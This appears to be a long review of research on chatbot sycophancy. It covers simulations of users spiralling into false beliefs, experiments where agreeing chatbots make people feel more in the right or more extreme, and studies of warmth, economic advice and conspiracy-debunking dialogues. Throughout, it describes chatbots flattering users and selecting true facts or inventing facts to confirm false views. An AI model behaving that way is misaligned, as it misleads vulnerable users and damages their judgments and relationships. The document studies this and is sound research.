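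A naive user thinks that every reply is an honest, randomly chosen fact. She therefore multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when a reply supports it, and divides them by 1.5 when a reply supports the truth. If she starts out 50% sure of the falsehood, then after twelve more confirmations than contradictions her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which makes her about 99.2% sure.

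Now suppose half of the replies are sycophantic. When she voices the false view, the chatbot supports it in all of the sycophantic replies and 40% of the honest ones, or 70% overall. Her confidence in the falsehood will tend to grow, so she will voice it more often and get more support for it. If the chatbot can invent facts, this loop sustains itself once more than one in six replies is sycophantic, because a user who voices the falsehood then hears it confirmed more often than contradicted.

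The loop can also lead her to the truth if early replies happen to push her that way. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, the two outcomes are equally likely, and about half of naive users become nearly certain of the falsehood. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran Chandra and colleagues' model for 50 rounds. Among naive users, 44.5% became nearly certain of the falsehood when 80% of replies were sycophantic, and 50.6% did when all of them were. With a completely honest chatbot, a run of misleading facts would eventually make about 0.8% of users nearly certain of it.

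Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, whatever the user believed. However often it made things up, naive users spiralled significantly less often with it than with the sycophantic chatbot, so inaccuracy alone does not explain the spiralling.

### Misleading people with true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested one fix a developer might try, which is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Their chatbot reported only true facts but still chose the fact that best supported the user's view. Spirals became less common, but they remained significantly more frequent than with an honest chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

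Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore support a false view with a true fact in nearly two rounds out of three. The share of naive users who would eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, calculated from the model's probabilities, is about 15%, or about 12% if four in five replies were sycophantic. These figures assume conversations of unlimited length and would be somewhat lower over 100 rounds.

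Real chatbots have far more than two facts to choose from. With five facts, the chance that at least one supports the falsehood is 92%, and with ten it is over 99%. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations could remind the user that her friend cancelled three dinners and leave out the night the friend drove her to hospital. Every sentence would be accurate, so a fact-checker would find no errors.

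### What changes when the user knows

The naive user reasons perfectly, but from a false assumption. Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She first considers every rate of sycophancy equally likely, then estimates the true rate during the conversation.

The simplest case is a user who already knows that half the replies are sycophantic and that the chatbot may invent facts. When she voices the false view, she can expect a validating reply with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the view is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is not. Each validation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, whereas the naive user would use 1.5. She would need 35 validating replies in a row to become 99% sure. Only an honest reply would contradict her, so a contradiction keeps its full weight and cancels about three validations.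 If she updates her belief this way, she tends to drift back towards the truth, while the naive user who gets the same replies drifts away from it.

A validating reply is stronger evidence when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them. If she knows that half the replies are sycophantic but that none of the facts are invented, a validating reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.52, or about 1.38. A contradiction is stronger evidence than it would be from an honest source, because the chatbot may have looked for a fact on her side and failed to find one.

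Knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic protects a careful user almost completely. In Konigsberg's simulation, fewer than 0.2% of these informed users spiralled at any rate of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues chart rates below 2% for all their longer conversations, but they still found a significant effect when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that, fewer users spiralled, because constant flattery is easier to recognise. Informed users were at greater risk when the chatbot could use only true facts than when it could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. Another likely reason is that selected facts are still informative, so they move a careful user's beliefs further in both directions.

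With 10,000 simulated conversations per setting, even tiny effects are statistically significant, and this one has to be tiny for a mathematical reason. For the user who knows that half the replies are sycophantic, voicing the falsehood brings a validating reply 70% of the time, which multiplies her odds on it by 0.8/0.7, and a contradiction 30% of the time, which multiplies them by 0.2/0.3. On average her odds are multiplied by 0.7 × 0.8/0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2/0.3, which is exactly 1. They therefore behave like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching $99, however long he plays and however he varies his bets. The French mathematician Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939.

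A user who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the chatbot will reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99. Even with an honest chatbot, she would eventually reach that confidence in about 0.8% of conversations, so sycophancy that she fully understands can add only a few tenths of a percentage point. If she has to estimate the rate of sycophancy, the limit holds on average over the rates she considered possible, and her risk may be slightly higher with some particular chatbots.

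Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is fair, but in this model a perfectly honest chatbot would also leave several million of a billion users nearly certain of something false.

The choice of 99% also matters, because someone might end a friendship when she is only 80% sure that the friend despises her. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so by Ville's inequality even a well-informed user could wrongly become that sure in up to a quarter of conversations. With honest evidence of this quality, she would eventually make the same mistake about 20% of the time. Sycophancy still adds little risk for a user who understands it, but the model is less reassuring about the ordinary decisions that people make on weak evidence.

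The informed user is reassuring only to the extent that real people resemble her. She knows exactly how the chatbot picks its flattering replies, and the only thing she doesn't know is how often it flatters. Chandra and colleagues review studies in which some real users discount slanted advice, but others notice a chatbot's flattery and welcome it. Chi and colleagues found that readers also fail to notice many endorsements.

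### What the models leave out

The models do not include emotion. A chatbot would be equally likely to say "I'm sorry, that hurts" whether or not the friend despised the user (a likelihood ratio of 1), so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing about the friend from the reply. On this account, endorsement distorts belief but comfort alone does not. Real users may still mistake comfort for endorsement. They may also find it easier to question a painful belief once they feel calmer, as Carl Rogers expected, which these models cannot represent.

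Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a liking for flattery. They track H, the logarithm of the user's odds on the false view, which is zero when she is undecided. In their simplest case, H changes at the rate aH − 2r sinh(H). The first term is the chatbot's push, whose strength, a, is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much she enjoys it, so it is zero if either factor is. The second term is her own tendency to return to indecision, which grows faster than the push as she becomes more extreme. If a is below 2r, she always returns to indecision. Above that threshold, she settles on one side or the other. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, she settles at about 90% confidence. The model thus allows someone to hold a belief firmly without becoming ever more certain of it, but Ghosh and colleagues chose their numbers for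 illustration rather than estimating them from real people.

They also add evidence from outside the loop, which Chandra and colleagues' user never gets. In their equation, strong enough outside evidence removes the false resting point, and the user's belief returns to the objective view. In ordinary life such evidence arrives unprompted, as when the friend rings to apologise or a colleague mentions that the friend's father is in hospital. It is unusual for a user to hear about her friend only from a chatbot for 100 rounds, although someone who has withdrawn from other people may come close.

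Trust does not grow in these models either, because the naive user trusts the chatbot completely from the start and the informed user already knows what kind of source it is. But people often judge a source by whether it agrees with them, and this can be reasonable. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge that is right 90% of the time or a poor one that is right half the time. If it agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the claim to about 90% and her confidence that the chatbot is a good judge from 50% to about 60%, so its next agreement will count for more. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything she said, neither increase is warranted. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a similar process in which a user relies more and more on a chatbot that reflects her own view, until her beliefs lose contact with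 the world she shares with other people.

Other people could help correct the user, or she could mislead them. Konigsberg simulated the second possibility by having her talk to another person for ten rounds after she used the chatbot. If the chatbot had been fully sycophantic, that person ended up 11 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the chatbot had been honest. The loss was still about 10 points when the user was informed and had not been deluded herself. Konigsberg calls this contagion and concludes that vigilant users protect themselves but not the people they talk to.

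That conclusion is too strong, because an informed user who detects a fully sycophantic chatbot ignores it, stays near 50% confidence, and has little to pass on. Her listener does worse than if she had learned the truth from an honest chatbot, but mainly because he learns less from her, and he doesn't necessarily pick up a false belief. He also never argues with her, as a real friend might.

These simulations fix the rate of sycophancy, but a real chatbot and its user can influence each other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that a model of two-way influence fitted the chat logs of people with delusional beliefs better than a model in which the user was the main driver.

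A slanted source can still help people who allow for the slant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a model in which two users lean in opposite directions and a chatbot slants its advice towards each of them. If they expect exactly as much slant as they get, they subtract it, and the remaining information brings their choices closer together. The advice drives them apart only if each user underestimates the slant by more than half of the original gap between them.

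## Does one validating conversation make people more certain?

A single conversation can change how people judge themselves, at least when the chatbot takes sides. People whose chatbot backs them in a quarrel think better of their own conduct afterward than people whose chatbot blames them. In political discussions, a chatbot that agrees with people makes them slightly surer of their views. These experiments mostly test endorsement, and hardly any test comfort separately. In the one that came closest, a warmer tone had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were.

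### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models approve of what users do, and ran three experiments on how such approval affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. Two of the experiments used vignettes based on four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Forum users had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had judged the writer not at fault. Each participant read one post, imagined having written it, and then read one of two replies. One was GPT-4o's original reply, which took the writer's side. The other was GPT-4o's rewrite of that reply, which used a human commenter's arguments to blame the writer but kept the original style.

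Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated from 1 to 7 how right or wrong their own behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of those three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

For the remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited 800 people who remembered a real conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business. Each participant discussed their conflict in a live chat with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

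The table shows the average rating with the agreeing chatbot minus the average with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Vignettes, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one chat. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report imply that participants in the live chat rated how right they were at about 5.2 on average with the agreeing chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. They rated their willingness to make amends at about 4.4 and 4.9, so the typical participant with the agreeing chatbot was still more willing than unwilling. Of the messages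 participants wrote to the other person, 75% contained an apology or admission of fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

Participants also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chat, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it 8% to 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, or 0.61 points on the seven-point scale.

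Participants trusted the reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but its verdict swayed them about as much. In the live chat, people praised the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. They seem more like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, who takes every reply as honest evidence, than the informed user.

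Cheng and colleagues measured how favorably people judged their own conduct, not how certain they were of that judgment, although they describe the result as greater conviction. They did not measure narrowing either, but the chat transcripts give a reason to suspect it. The agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and it suggested considering that person's perspective far less often, in fewer than 10% of its messages. A user who hears only about her own side has little to prompt her to think of other explanations. However, this analysis was exploratory and does not show that the omissions caused the change in ratings. The disapproving chatbot would naturally talk more about the other person, because it had to argue that the user had treated them badly.

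### What the disapproving chatbot did

The live experiment compared a chatbot that approved with one that condemned. It had no neutral chatbot and no group that didn't chat. The gap between the two groups is the sum of two effects:

agreeing − disapproving = (agreeing − no chat) + (no chat − disapproving)

Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate how right they thought they were only after the chat, so they can't tell how far either group moved. A one-point gap between the groups could mean that the agreeing chatbot raised people's ratings by a point and the disapproving one had no effect, or that the agreeing one had no effect and the disapproving one lowered ratings by a point. The second explanation is plausible, since eight rounds with a chatbot that calls their behaviour morally unacceptable would make most people reconsider.

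The gap is still troubling, however it arose. The researchers assigned the verdicts at random, so at least one group shifted its moral judgment because of a verdict the chatbot would have given anybody.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. If so, people may well read approval into a sympathetic reply too, even if it doesn't address who was right. But this makes a neutral condition more useful, because it would show how much approval people infer when a reply doesn't express any.

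The best comparison depends on the decision. A developer choosing between an agreeable chatbot and a severe one needs the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured. A user deciding whether to write to a chatbot or go to bed needs a comparison with not chatting. If she would otherwise phone her sister, she needs a comparison with that call, and sisters also tend to take sides. The agreeing version in the live chat was fairly realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, but almost nobody uses a chatbot instructed to condemn them.

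### Political conversations with a control group

Steve Rathje and his co-authors included the missing control group, though they studied politics, not personal conflicts. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the groups in the first experiment, in which 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o:

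- One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had instructions to validate and affirm their perspective.
- Another discussed it with a chatbot that questioned their beliefs and presented alternatives.
- A third discussed it with an unprompted chatbot, which had no special instructions.
- The control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

Before and after the chat, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, so the study tests certainty and extremity much more directly than the experiments on quarrels do.

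Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. These changes are real but small, and it would take much more than one such chat to make a moderate person an extremist. Agreeing chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Like Cheng and colleagues' participants, people did not notice the slant. They considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased.

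In the first version of the preprint, the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group, though this result deserves some caution because the reported effect changed between versions. It still shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen a gap of 4.96 points (2.68 + 2.28) and could have attributed all of it to the agreeing chatbot, when 46% of it came from the disagreeable one. Nobody knows whether the effect would divide the same way in conversations about quarrels. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, most of the default chatbot's apparent effect on confidence came from the comparison group.

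A chat about pets is also an imperfect control, because the people who discussed gun control spent several minutes thinking about it and putting their views into words. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that merely thinking about an attitude can make it more extreme. Some of the 2.68 points could come from thinking about the topic rather than from the agreement.

People also discussed gun control with the unprompted chatbot, and it did not significantly increase the extremity of their views, so discussing the topic probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The result also contradicted the researchers' prediction that an ordinary chatbot would push people towards extremes. This is reassuring about short political chats with GPT-4o, but less so about personal conflicts, where the same model usually approved of what the user had done when it took an explicit stance.

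### Facts change attitudes, validation pleases

In their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), Rathje and colleagues tested which part of an agreeable conversation changes people's attitudes. They split both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that did not. For example, an agreeing chatbot that supplied facts might give a supporter of gun control statistics in favour of it, while the fact-free version would only affirm her view.

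When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots supplied no facts, Iyer reports, the two groups did not differ. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more.

This fits Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which a chatbot misled naive users with selected true facts. Some of the increase in certainty may still be warranted if people learned something new.

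The fact-free chatbot in this experiment affirmed people's political views without giving evidence for them, which is different from validating their emotions. If affirming people's views has little effect on how extreme those views are, emotional validation would probably have less, since "I can see why this upsets you" doesn't address whether gun control works.

This result is tentative, however. With about 240 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. Finding a significant difference between one pair of groups but not another also doesn't prove that the two differences are unequal. And the fact-free chatbots were again compared with each other. If contradiction without facts makes people defend their views more strongly, and agreement without facts encourages them, both groups could become more extreme by the same amount, and the comparison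 would show no difference. Detecting this would require comparing each group with the one that talked about pets.

The result may not carry over to quarrels either. Most adults have heard the main arguments about gun control and settled on a view, so further agreement adds little, but a user who is still upset about last night's quarrel with a friend may not have settled on a view of it. The chatbot also has few outside facts to offer, because nearly everything it knows about the friend comes from the user. It can still respond selectively to what she has told it, and Cheng and colleagues' agreeing chatbot rarely brought up the other person's perspective.

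### A milder alternative to disagreement

A chatbot can stop flattering people without opposing them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini, told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. They compared it with an unprompted version and two sycophantic ones, one mild and one strong. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, they gave their opinion and their confidence in it.

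The chatbot versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. But participants were more likely to lose confidence with the objective chatbot than with the unprompted one. With about 50 people per version, the study may have been too small to detect real differences in opinion change.

The lost confidence could mean that the unprompted chatbot was keeping people's confidence high, or that the objective one gave them new reasons for doubt. The unprompted version was not neutral. On a benchmark in which the user states an opinion before asking a question, it agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, about halfway between the objective version (54.8%) and the strongly sycophantic one (89.5%). Because an unprompted chatbot is already fairly sycophantic, experiments that use one as a baseline will tend to underestimate the effect of sycophancy.

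Participants found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was instructed to be respectful. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unprompted one.

### Warmth without a change of position

To learn what comfort does, researchers have to vary it while keeping the chatbot's position the same. Cheng and colleagues came closest to this in the vignette experiment with 804 people. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. Each participant saw either a friendly or a neutral reply, which either cleared or blamed them.

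In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the verdict changed judged rightness by about two points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. The tone had no significant effect on judged rightness or willingness to repair, and it did not significantly change the effect of the verdict. If the estimate for tone was about as precise as the one for the verdict, the experiment would usually have detected an effect of half a point, a quarter of the verdict's, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

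This is decent evidence that friendliness alone doesn't make people much more self-righteous. It is weaker evidence about emotional validation, because a reply can be friendly without telling the user that their hurt makes sense. The neutral replies may also have contained validation, since GPT-4o validates emotions in about nine out of ten replies to personal posts. And the participants were imagining someone else's quarrel, so they had little hurt of their own to soothe.

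Tone did affect trust slightly. Among participants who read neutral replies, those the AI agreed with rated it 0.61 points higher on moral trust. The published coefficients imply that this gap almost disappeared when the reply was friendly, although that difference was only just statistically significant.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang tested the effects of agreement and flattery separately. Their chatbot either adapted its stance to the user's opinion or didn't, and it either spoke plainly or used a chatty style with explicit praise and validation. Among their 224 participants, agreement increased trust in the plain chatbot by making it seem more genuine, but it made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust. People apparently grow suspicious when a chatbot both praises them and agrees with everything. That may protect some users from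 the most obvious sycophancy, but it also suggests that agreement in a neutral tone is more persuasive than gushing. The experiment measured trust, so it does not show whether anyone became more certain of an opinion.

Other evidence suggests that warmth can be harmful. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Participants earned £0.10 per question. A warm or neutral chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

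People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. Both gave the same wrong answers, so the difference must come from the style. Warmth did not have this effect by discouraging people from checking the answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, with some always looking things up and others never doing so. Yazan and colleagues suspect that the warm style mattered because people were unsure of the answer.

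That may explain why warmth mattered here and not in the vignettes. Few people have an opinion about forest area per person, so they have little to go on except the chatbot. The vignette participants had just read the whole story and could judge it for themselves. A distressed user could be in either position. She knows her quarrel with a friend far better than the chatbot does, but she is guessing about the friend's motives, as Yazan and colleagues' participants were guessing about forests. If a chatbot tells her that the friend has lost interest in her, its warmth might make that claim easier to believe. Comfort would then do no harm by itself but would make a bad endorsement more harmful.

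Warmth and content are also hard to vary separately. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied both a chatbot's style (warm or neutral) and whether its replies used the user's context. Participants found even the neutral chatbot warmer when it used that context. A chatbot that mentions the user's cancelled evening may therefore seem caring even if its wording is dry, and researchers who change only the wording will change perceived warmth less than they intend.

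None of these experiments gave upset people comfort without a verdict and compared them with people who got neither. To do that with the cancelled evening, researchers would need four kinds of reply:

| | No endorsement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| **No comfort** | "When did she cancel?" | "She doesn't respect you. When did she cancel?" |
| **Comfort** | "I'm sorry, that hurts. When did she cancel?" | "I'm sorry, that hurts. She doesn't respect you. When did she cancel?" |

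The left-hand column would show the effect of comfort alone, and comparing the two columns would show whether comfort makes endorsement more persuasive. A further group that didn't chat would show whether even the plain question changes anything. Participants would have to rate their certainty and list the explanations they take seriously both before and after the chat.

Such an experiment would have to be large. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, participants' ratings of how right they were had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, judging by the margin of error. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect like the one they found, and about 1,000 per group for the same chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a point.

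## When does talking to a chatbot move people away from their first view?

People often move away from their first view when a chatbot tells them something they hadn't considered, even if the chatbot favors that view. In an experiment on economic decisions, a mildly sycophantic chatbot made people's choices less one-sided than they were without a chat. In other experiments, conversations with chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. New information explains both results better than warmth does. Psychologists have long suspected that being heard without judgment makes people more open-minded by itself, and experiments with human listeners give that idea some support.

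### Advice on thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. Some had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on values, such as how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, or on willingness to take risks. They took the tasks from an earlier study, which made it harder to choose tasks that would favour a particular result.

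Participants read each task and said which of two options they were leaning towards. They then either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline chatbot had instructions to be friendly and brief. A more sycophantic version also had instructions to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

Both versions of the chatbot mostly raised considerations that supported the participant's leaning (62% for the baseline and 77% for the more sycophantic version). If people had simply followed this advice, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. The table shows the gap between their average choices, in standard deviations.

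| Before deciding | Gap between opposite-leaning groups | Change from no chat |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | |
| Baseline chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap, and both sides moved by about the same amount. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this convergence but did not move the groups further apart. The last change in the table is too small to distinguish from zero.

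Two of the published chats illustrate the difference. In one task, each of three strangers had $3 and could put some of it into a fund that would grow by a fifth and then be split equally. One participant who leaned towards giving little talked to the baseline chatbot, which said that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver but that the group would gain. That participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning gave nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot said that protecting their own interests could spare them disappointment.

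Few experts expected convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. The experts had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have nudged them towards that prediction.

The figure of 0.22 is probably too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as voting or not voting. If most people who lean towards voting will vote anyway, anything that makes choices more erratic will tend to shrink the gap between them and people who lean against it. In an analysis that also adjusted for differences between people and tasks, replacing the choices in these three tasks with ratings of certainty reduced the convergence from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. This effect is modest but still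 the opposite of what most of the experts predicted.

The chats also made people more confident that they had chosen well. In tasks with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the added confidence was warranted. In the other tasks, nobody can check whether it was. But people did not become surer that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured. A study that measured only confidence would have missed that their choices became more moderate.

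### Why choices converged

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with their model, in which users subtract the slant they expect. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest in shares. One leans towards $40 and the other towards $60, and the chatbot's honest estimate is $50. It shifts its advice $5 towards each person's view, recommending $45 to the first and $55 to the second. If both expect this shift, they undo it and arrive at $50. If each then averages that $50 with their own view, they choose $45 and $55, and the gap between them falls from $20 to $10.

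If the chatbot shades its advice by $10 when users expect it to shade by $5, the gap shrinks only to $15. This matches the finding that the more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence.

However, the gap would also narrow, to $15, if people took the original advice at face value. Convergence therefore does not prove that people discounted anything, since the slant may have been mild. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which is more direct evidence of discounting. These frequent users may have learned what to expect from chatbots, but they may also differ from other people in other ways.

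People can discount a chatbot's bias when they notice it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two treatments rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. But participants in the experiments on quarrels and politics mostly did not notice that an agreeing chatbot was biased, and people can't discount a bias they don't notice.

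There is better evidence that information mattered. Accuracy improved, and choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. In tasks with a right answer, choices also converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs of other explanations.

| Rival explanation | What they found |
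|---|---|
| Chatting gave people time to think | Longer chats did not go with more convergence |
| The chatbot's questions made people reflect | More questions did not go with more convergence |
| Opposing arguments were newer to people and so counted for more | Supporting arguments had about as much influence, or slightly more |
| Support made criticism easier to accept | Opposing arguments and facts did no better alongside more support |
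| Obvious flattery backfired | The more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence |

The last finding comes from random assignment. The others are correlations within the baseline chats, so they are only suggestive. For example, a chatbot may ask more questions when someone is stubborn, which could hide a benefit of asking. The fourth row comes closest to testing whether kindness makes people more open to criticism, but the researchers counted supporting arguments, which are closer to endorsement than to comfort.

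### Do users want more flattery than they get?

These results would be less reassuring if companies had a reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the baseline one (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though chance could explain that difference. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, but the other chatbot condemned them. Perhaps people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get from chatbots.

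When participants could say which tasks they preferred to discuss with the chatbot, they favoured complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and were less keen to discuss moral ones. They did not favour the tasks in which the chatbot's advice did the least to make participants' choices more alike.

To find out whether the baseline chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model, on average, raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the enhanced version. Sycophancy showed no trend among models released since 2024. These were first replies to short questions about economic tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the same models behave when an upset user argues back.

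### Why a quarrel is different from a savings decision

Participants in this experiment gave the chatbot an accurate summary of the problem because the researchers had written the opening message and most people sent it unchanged. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend leaves out whatever she didn't notice or would rather not mention. The chatbot can calculate what a dollar in a shared fund will return, but it can't work out why her friend cancelled plans, so its slant makes up more of what it contributes when the conversation is about a quarrel.

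The tasks also involved little emotion. Dividing a hypothetical budget between milk and juice distresses few people and is unlikely to affect how they see themselves. Convergence was about as strong in the moral tasks, but the moral ones mostly involved anonymous strangers and a few dollars. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and point to the experiments on politics and conflict.

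Studies of three-minute chats about one-off decisions don't measure some outcomes that may matter for grieving or lonely users. A grieving user may have no decision to make. A widower who asks whether he should have called the doctor sooner can no longer act on the answer, but he risks becoming certain of a harsh judgment of himself. A lonely user may come for the conversation itself, and the relevant outcome might be whether she calls a friend the next week.

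### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Other experiments have tested beliefs that people hold much more firmly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The treatment group then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. A control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

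In the first experiment, confidence fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, an effect of 1.15 standard deviations. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points, or 0.79 standard deviations. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, they found no significant rebound. The conversations also slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories that had not come up in them.

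The effects look especially large in standard deviations because the researchers included only people who started in the top half of the scale, which leaves little variation. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, although 27% of those in the first experiment's treatment group dropped below the midpoint. People who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

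Several later studies found similar effects:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs that most experts reject. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers introduced the model as an AI or as an expert, or whether it sounded human.
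- Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied conspiracy theories about COVID-19. A chatbot labelled as AI lowered confidence by 7.9 points compared with a control group (0.63 standard deviations). People who believed they were debating a human moved by 13.8 points.
- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to antisemitic theories.

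Ballot and colleagues' study matters most as an independent replication. Its participants considered the chatbot less neutral when they knew it was an AI, which makes it unlikely that people changed their views simply because they see computers as neutral.

### Facts did more than rapport

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran an experiment with 1,290 believers, varying one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which part changed people's minds.

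| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard: argue against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform the person without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. In a second experiment, with the newer GPT-5.2, the full conversation lowered confidence by 0.88 standard deviations more than an unrelated chat did. A single tailored message produced about 79% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on building a relationship.

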